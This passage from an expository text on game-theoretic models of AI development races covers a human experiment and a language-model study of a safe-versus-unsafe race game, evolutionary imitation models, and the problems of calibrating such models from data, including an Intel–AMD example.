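| Gan | Capability, compute and safety knowledge | One fixed research share | Nash in fixed shares | Same research share for every laboratory | Takeoff lasts 18 months when racing and 69 under a common rule |
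| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | None that changes | Divide resources between speed and safety | Equilibrium of a one-off choice | None; limits on resources are one policy option | More firms mean more speed and more danger |
| Choi and colleagues | What deployment and tests have revealed | Deploy now or test first | Equilibrium over two periods | Liability or rules on deployment | Firms may deploy too early or wait too long |

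## How people and language models play, and what data can calibrate

Most published models of AI rivalry assume that developers play equilibrium strategies. Two studies from 2026 recorded how players actually behave in a small AI race, the first with people and the second with language models.

### A race for £2

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies in the race game mentioned earlier, in which Safe adds 1 step of progress per round and Unsafe adds 1.5. Players also receive a stage payoff each round, shown here for the row player.

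| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds and ends with probability 0.2 after the fifth and each later round. The player who is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players get 50 units each. Only a winner or tied player can then suffer a setback, which means losing everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

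Unsafe gives a higher payoff in every round, whatever the rival does. Two players who both choose Unsafe also earn more per round than two who both choose Safe, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma. Only the risk of a setback can make it worthwhile for both to choose Safe. Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe expect 50 + 9 = 59 units each. If they always choose Unsafe, they each expect 68 units multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback, which is less than 59 once the maximum risk exceeds about 13 per cent.

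### The state of the race

The race is a stochastic game whose state consists of the round number and each player's count of Unsafe choices. These three numbers determine the progress gap (half the difference between the counts) and each player's earnings so far. After t rounds, a player who has chosen Unsafe n times and whose rival has chosen it k times has earned t + 1.4n − 0.4k.

The round number only rises, so a modeller who sets a last round can solve the game backwards from that round. A limit of 30 rounds would cut short only 0.3 per cent of races and leave 9,455 states.

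Fernández Domingos and Han instead compare four simple strategies. One always chooses Safe, one always chooses Unsafe, and the other two open with Safe or Unsafe respectively and then copy the rival's previous choice. When the maximum risk is 10 or 60 per cent, both players choose Unsafe throughout in every equilibrium among these strategies. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both to open with Safe and then copy each other, so both keep choosing Safe.

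When the setback risk is 90 per cent, a player can do better by losing than by sharing the win. Against a rival that always chooses Unsafe, a player who opens with Safe and then copies the rival finishes half a step behind, but faces no setback risk and earns 16.6 units on average. Choosing Unsafe from the start would bring a half share of the prize, but only if no setback occurred, so the expected total is 6.8 units.

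### What people did

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 338 participants and their 2,888 decisions from the second round onward.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Unsafe choices in the four-strategy equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 100% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 100% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 0% |

Participants responded far less to the risk than the equilibrium predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the hypothesis that people would play more safely at 90 per cent risk than at 60, but they found no difference. They also expected a participant's choice among six gambles to predict Unsafe play, but it did not.

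People chose Unsafe more often at 10 per cent, but this comparison is weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group after seeing that the first participants did not behave as their model had predicted. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the new group, compared with 23 and 43 per cent of the other two groups. The difference is no longer statistically significant once the analysis controls for nationality, other personal characteristics and the course of the race.

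The remaining findings are exploratory. The clearest is that participants tended to follow their rival. After a participant chose Safe, the odds that they would choose Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. In the preregistered type of analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline, the factor is only 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance. Part of the larger estimate may therefore reflect pairs that chose Unsafe more often throughout.

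In a Markov perfect equilibrium, players would ignore their rival's latest choice, because the state already counts every Unsafe choice and the latest one adds no information about future payoffs. Participants who react to it are playing something closer to retaliation or imitation. However, the analysis controls for the progress gap but not for the two counts of Unsafe choices, so the apparent reaction to the latest choice may be a response to the counts.

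The paper's title refers to players who fall behind. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis omits the participant's first-round choice (p = 0.113). The estimated effect also changes sign for participants whose own last choice was Unsafe. The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the idea that players who fall behind take more risks.

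Each participant played only one race, so nobody could learn from an earlier one. Players with experience might come closer to equilibrium.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* compares the human participants with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the humans chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models chose Unsafe most often, at 73 to 83 per cent.

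The models also reacted differently to the maximum risk. The study gives a full breakdown for five of them, based on ten races at each level:

| Model | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

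Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply to risk. It chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, as in the four-strategy equilibrium. Overall, it chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time, which suggests that it mostly chose Safe at the middle level too, where the equilibrium is Unsafe.

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human average, but an average doesn't show how much people differed from each other. A clustering algorithm sorted the recorded races into eleven common patterns of play. People produced all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's races fell into two. A modeller who used one language model to represent several companies would therefore miss most of the variety among people.

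The study also included races with three, four and five players, but only for the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as the number of players grew.

These figures don't isolate the effect of competition, because adding players also changed the payoffs. The players share a fixed benefit of 4 per round, and each Safe choice costs 1. If everyone chooses Safe, each player earns 0.33 per round with three players, 0 with four and −0.2 with five. The instructions also became longer, and there was no matching two-player group.

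It is unclear whether the seven models understood the race, because the study tested comprehension in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of them. Qwen recalled the rules correctly in 97 per cent of its answers, but worked out the next state correctly in only 22 per cent and the expected payoff in 17 per cent.

### What the experiments leave out

Neither study shows how real companies behave. The human participants risked a few pounds in a session of about 20 minutes, whereas a release decision at an AI company may involve managers, investors and lawyers. Players in the race see each other's choices immediately and can't negotiate. A setback harms only the player who suffers it, so the game leaves out the shared disaster that is central to many models of AI competition. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was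 due to competition.

Another problem with using language models as stand-ins for companies is that their play depends heavily on how the prompt describes the executive's willingness to take risks. *Humans Are More Diverse* varied this description. Going from the most cautious version to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, so a researcher could get a safe race or a reckless one by changing a sentence in the prompt.

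### Strategies that spread by imitation

Evolutionary game theory does not require players to calculate an equilibrium. In Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, a population of 100 developers repeatedly races in pairs. Some always work safely, some never do, and some open safely and then copy their rival. Developers sometimes compare their results with another developer's and switch to its strategy with probability

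1/(1 + e^(−β(f′ − f))),

where f is the developer's own average payoff, f′ is the other's and β measures how strongly success attracts imitators. Occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random. The model then predicts how often each strategy prevails in the long run.

The result depends on how many development steps the race takes. A safe developer needs W steps, while an unsafe one works s times as fast and needs only W/s. When the race is short, the final prize B matters far more than the income from each step. With payoffs measured in units of B/W and p as the probability that an always-unsafe developer loses everything, the payoffs are approximately:

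| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | ½ | 0 |
| Unsafe | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if p > 1 − 1/s. But the strategy that spreads more easily is the one that earns more in a population divided equally between the two. Safety earns more in that population if ½ > (1 − p)·3s/2, or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two cutoffs are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, developers would be better off if all worked safely, but imitation leads them to work unsafely. Han and colleagues argue that regulation is useful in this range. The range grows when each race has more than two developers, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones.

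Imitation can also select one equilibrium when there are several. In the table above, mutual unsafe work is an equilibrium at any p below 1. Mutual safety is also an equilibrium if ½ ≥ (1 − p)s, which requires p ≥ 0.67 when s = 1.5. Both are therefore equilibria at p = 0.7, where imitation favours unsafe work, and at p = 0.85, where it favours safety.

In a very long race, the income from each step matters more than the prize. If nobody detects unsafe work, the stage payoffs are the same as in the human experiment. Two unsafe developers then earn more than two safe ones when p is below 0.5, but the strategy of starting safely and then copying the rival spreads once p exceeds 0.25. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking between cutoffs like these.

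This recommendation is fragile. The social welfare they calculate is the average payoff of the developers and leaves out harm to the public. They also assume that a developer who copies an unsafe rival faces no setback, even though it works unsafely in every step but the first. If it faced the same risk as its rival, the lower cutoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.5 and the conflict would disappear. Han and colleagues find that the conflict also disappears when race participants share the damage from a setback.

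Results also depend on who imitates whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed developers in networks where each competes only with its neighbours. Using a regular grid changed the results little. But in networks where a few developers have many connections and most have few, unsafe work became less common for almost every combination of speed and risk.

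### Whether imitation suits companies

One objection to the imitation model is that AI companies plan ahead and study their rivals closely. They also have few rivals and may take part in only one decisive race, so there is no large population in which successful strategies could spread. A company that expects a new safety law next year can change its plans today, whereas a developer in the model reacts only after the law has changed somebody's payoff.

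The usual reply is that imitation often produces the same strategies as planning. Fernández Domingos and Han applied an imitation model to their four strategies and found that the one that prevails at each risk level is also an equilibrium strategy. In that case, a modeller doesn't have to decide whether companies plan or imitate. But the result covers only four strategies, and the full race allows many more.

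The human data also did not clearly support strong imitation. To match the participants' behaviour, Fernández Domingos and Han had to set β at 0.01, with frequent random changes of strategy. At that value, a developer has only a 62 per cent chance of switching to a strategy that earns 50 units more, which is half the prize. The fitted model therefore reproduces the data largely by assuming a lot of noise. Imitation models are more useful for showing which practices could spread among many firms than for predicting how three or four large laboratories will respond to a new rule.

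### What data can and cannot measure

With either approach, the modeller needs numbers. Developers' release dates, revenue and publicly known incidents can inform the actions, stage payoffs and transition probabilities. These data are incomplete, because a release date doesn't show which tests a developer skipped and some incidents never become public.

Even accurate records may be too short to show whether mutual compliance is an equilibrium. In the two-developer example, with restrictions that last ten periods on average and δ = 0.9, it is an equilibrium if each developer that cuts raises the probability of an incident by at least 14 percentage points. If an analyst has records of ten periods in which exactly one developer cut and no incident followed, they can rule out only probabilities above 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, so the true value could be on either side of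 the cutoff. The analyst would need 20 such periods to rule out 14 per cent.

The hazard of a permanent disaster is much harder to measure, because anyone still collecting data has not seen one, however high the hazard was. A long safe record is also weak evidence about the future if the hazard rises with capability. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, acknowledges that the data needed to estimate the risks and gains of unsafe development are usually unavailable early on. Gan's model, for example, took its risk of catastrophe from a scenario.

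Discount factors are private too, and a developer's choices reveal them only partly. If both developers in the original example always comply, an analyst who trusts the model can infer that each has a δ of at least 0.833. If both always cut, the analyst learns nothing about δ, because mutual cutting is an equilibrium at every value. The analyst may also be unable to tell impatience from fear of disaster, since the two can combine into a single effective discount factor.

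### Estimating a model from Intel and AMD

Economists often estimate several unknown inputs together by finding the values at which a model best reproduces observed behaviour. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) estimated a dynamic model of the personal computer processor market using data from 1993 to 2004. In their model, Intel and AMD choose prices and how much to invest in better chips, and consumers decide when to upgrade, knowing that chips will improve and become cheaper.

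Goettler and Gordon (2009) explain in *Competition and Innovation in the Microprocessor Industry*, an earlier draft, that the state must include the chips people already own, because a processor lasts for years. Someone who bought a fast chip last month is unlikely to buy another today, so today's sales affect both firms' demand for years.

The estimated model predicts that without AMD, product quality would have improved 4.2 per cent faster, but higher prices would have cost consumers $12 billion a year. A seller of durable goods must keep improving them to persuade existing owners to upgrade, even if it has no rival. When Goettler and Gordon instead exclude AMD from half the market, they find that consumers gain, because the benefits of faster innovation compound over time. The results suggest that an additional competitor doesn't always speed up development, though the percentage can't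 be applied to AI services, which customers often rent instead of buying.

Estimating such a model requires a long record of prices, sales and product quality under reasonably stable rules, and confidence that the firms were playing the model's equilibrium. The prediction for a market without AMD comes from removing AMD from the estimated model and solving it again, so it depends on the model as well as the data. If the changed game has several equilibria, the original data may not show which one the firms would play.

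A model of AI developers would have to be estimated from a shorter record, and with more disputed measures of quality, than Goettler and Gordon had for processors. They could also leave out the possibility that a new processor ends the industry. An estimated model of AI developers might describe prices and ordinary investment well but still provide no information about the hazard that determines whether developers race or hold back.

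### Reporting results over ranges

When the data can't determine an input's value, the modeller should solve the game for every plausible value and report where the conclusion changes. For example, Cimpeanu and colleagues varied the risk of disaster from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and the speed of unsafe developers from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25. But they kept the prize, the benefit per step and the cost of safety fixed, so their results don't show how the conclusion depends on them.

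In the two-developer example, the question might be how much each developer that cuts must add to the probability of an incident for mutual compliance to be an equilibrium. The answer depends on the discount factor and the length of restrictions:

| Average restriction | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten periods | 23 points | 14 points | 10 points |
| Five periods | 30 points | 21 points | 17 points |
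| Two periods | 50 points | 41 points | 37 points |

The original example assumes 20 points, which is enough in three of the nine cases. The nine cases may not be equally likely, so one in three isn't necessarily the probability of compliance. Mutual cutting is also an equilibrium in all nine, so compliance may not happen even where the table shows it is possible.

The table can also show which inputs are worth measuring. At δ = 0.9, shortening restrictions from ten periods to two raises the requirement from 14 to 41 points. With ten-period restrictions, lowering δ from 0.95 to 0.8 raises the requirement only from 10 to 23 points. An analyst would therefore learn more from records of how long regulators keep products off the market, which are also easier to obtain, than from a precise estimate of the developers' patience.
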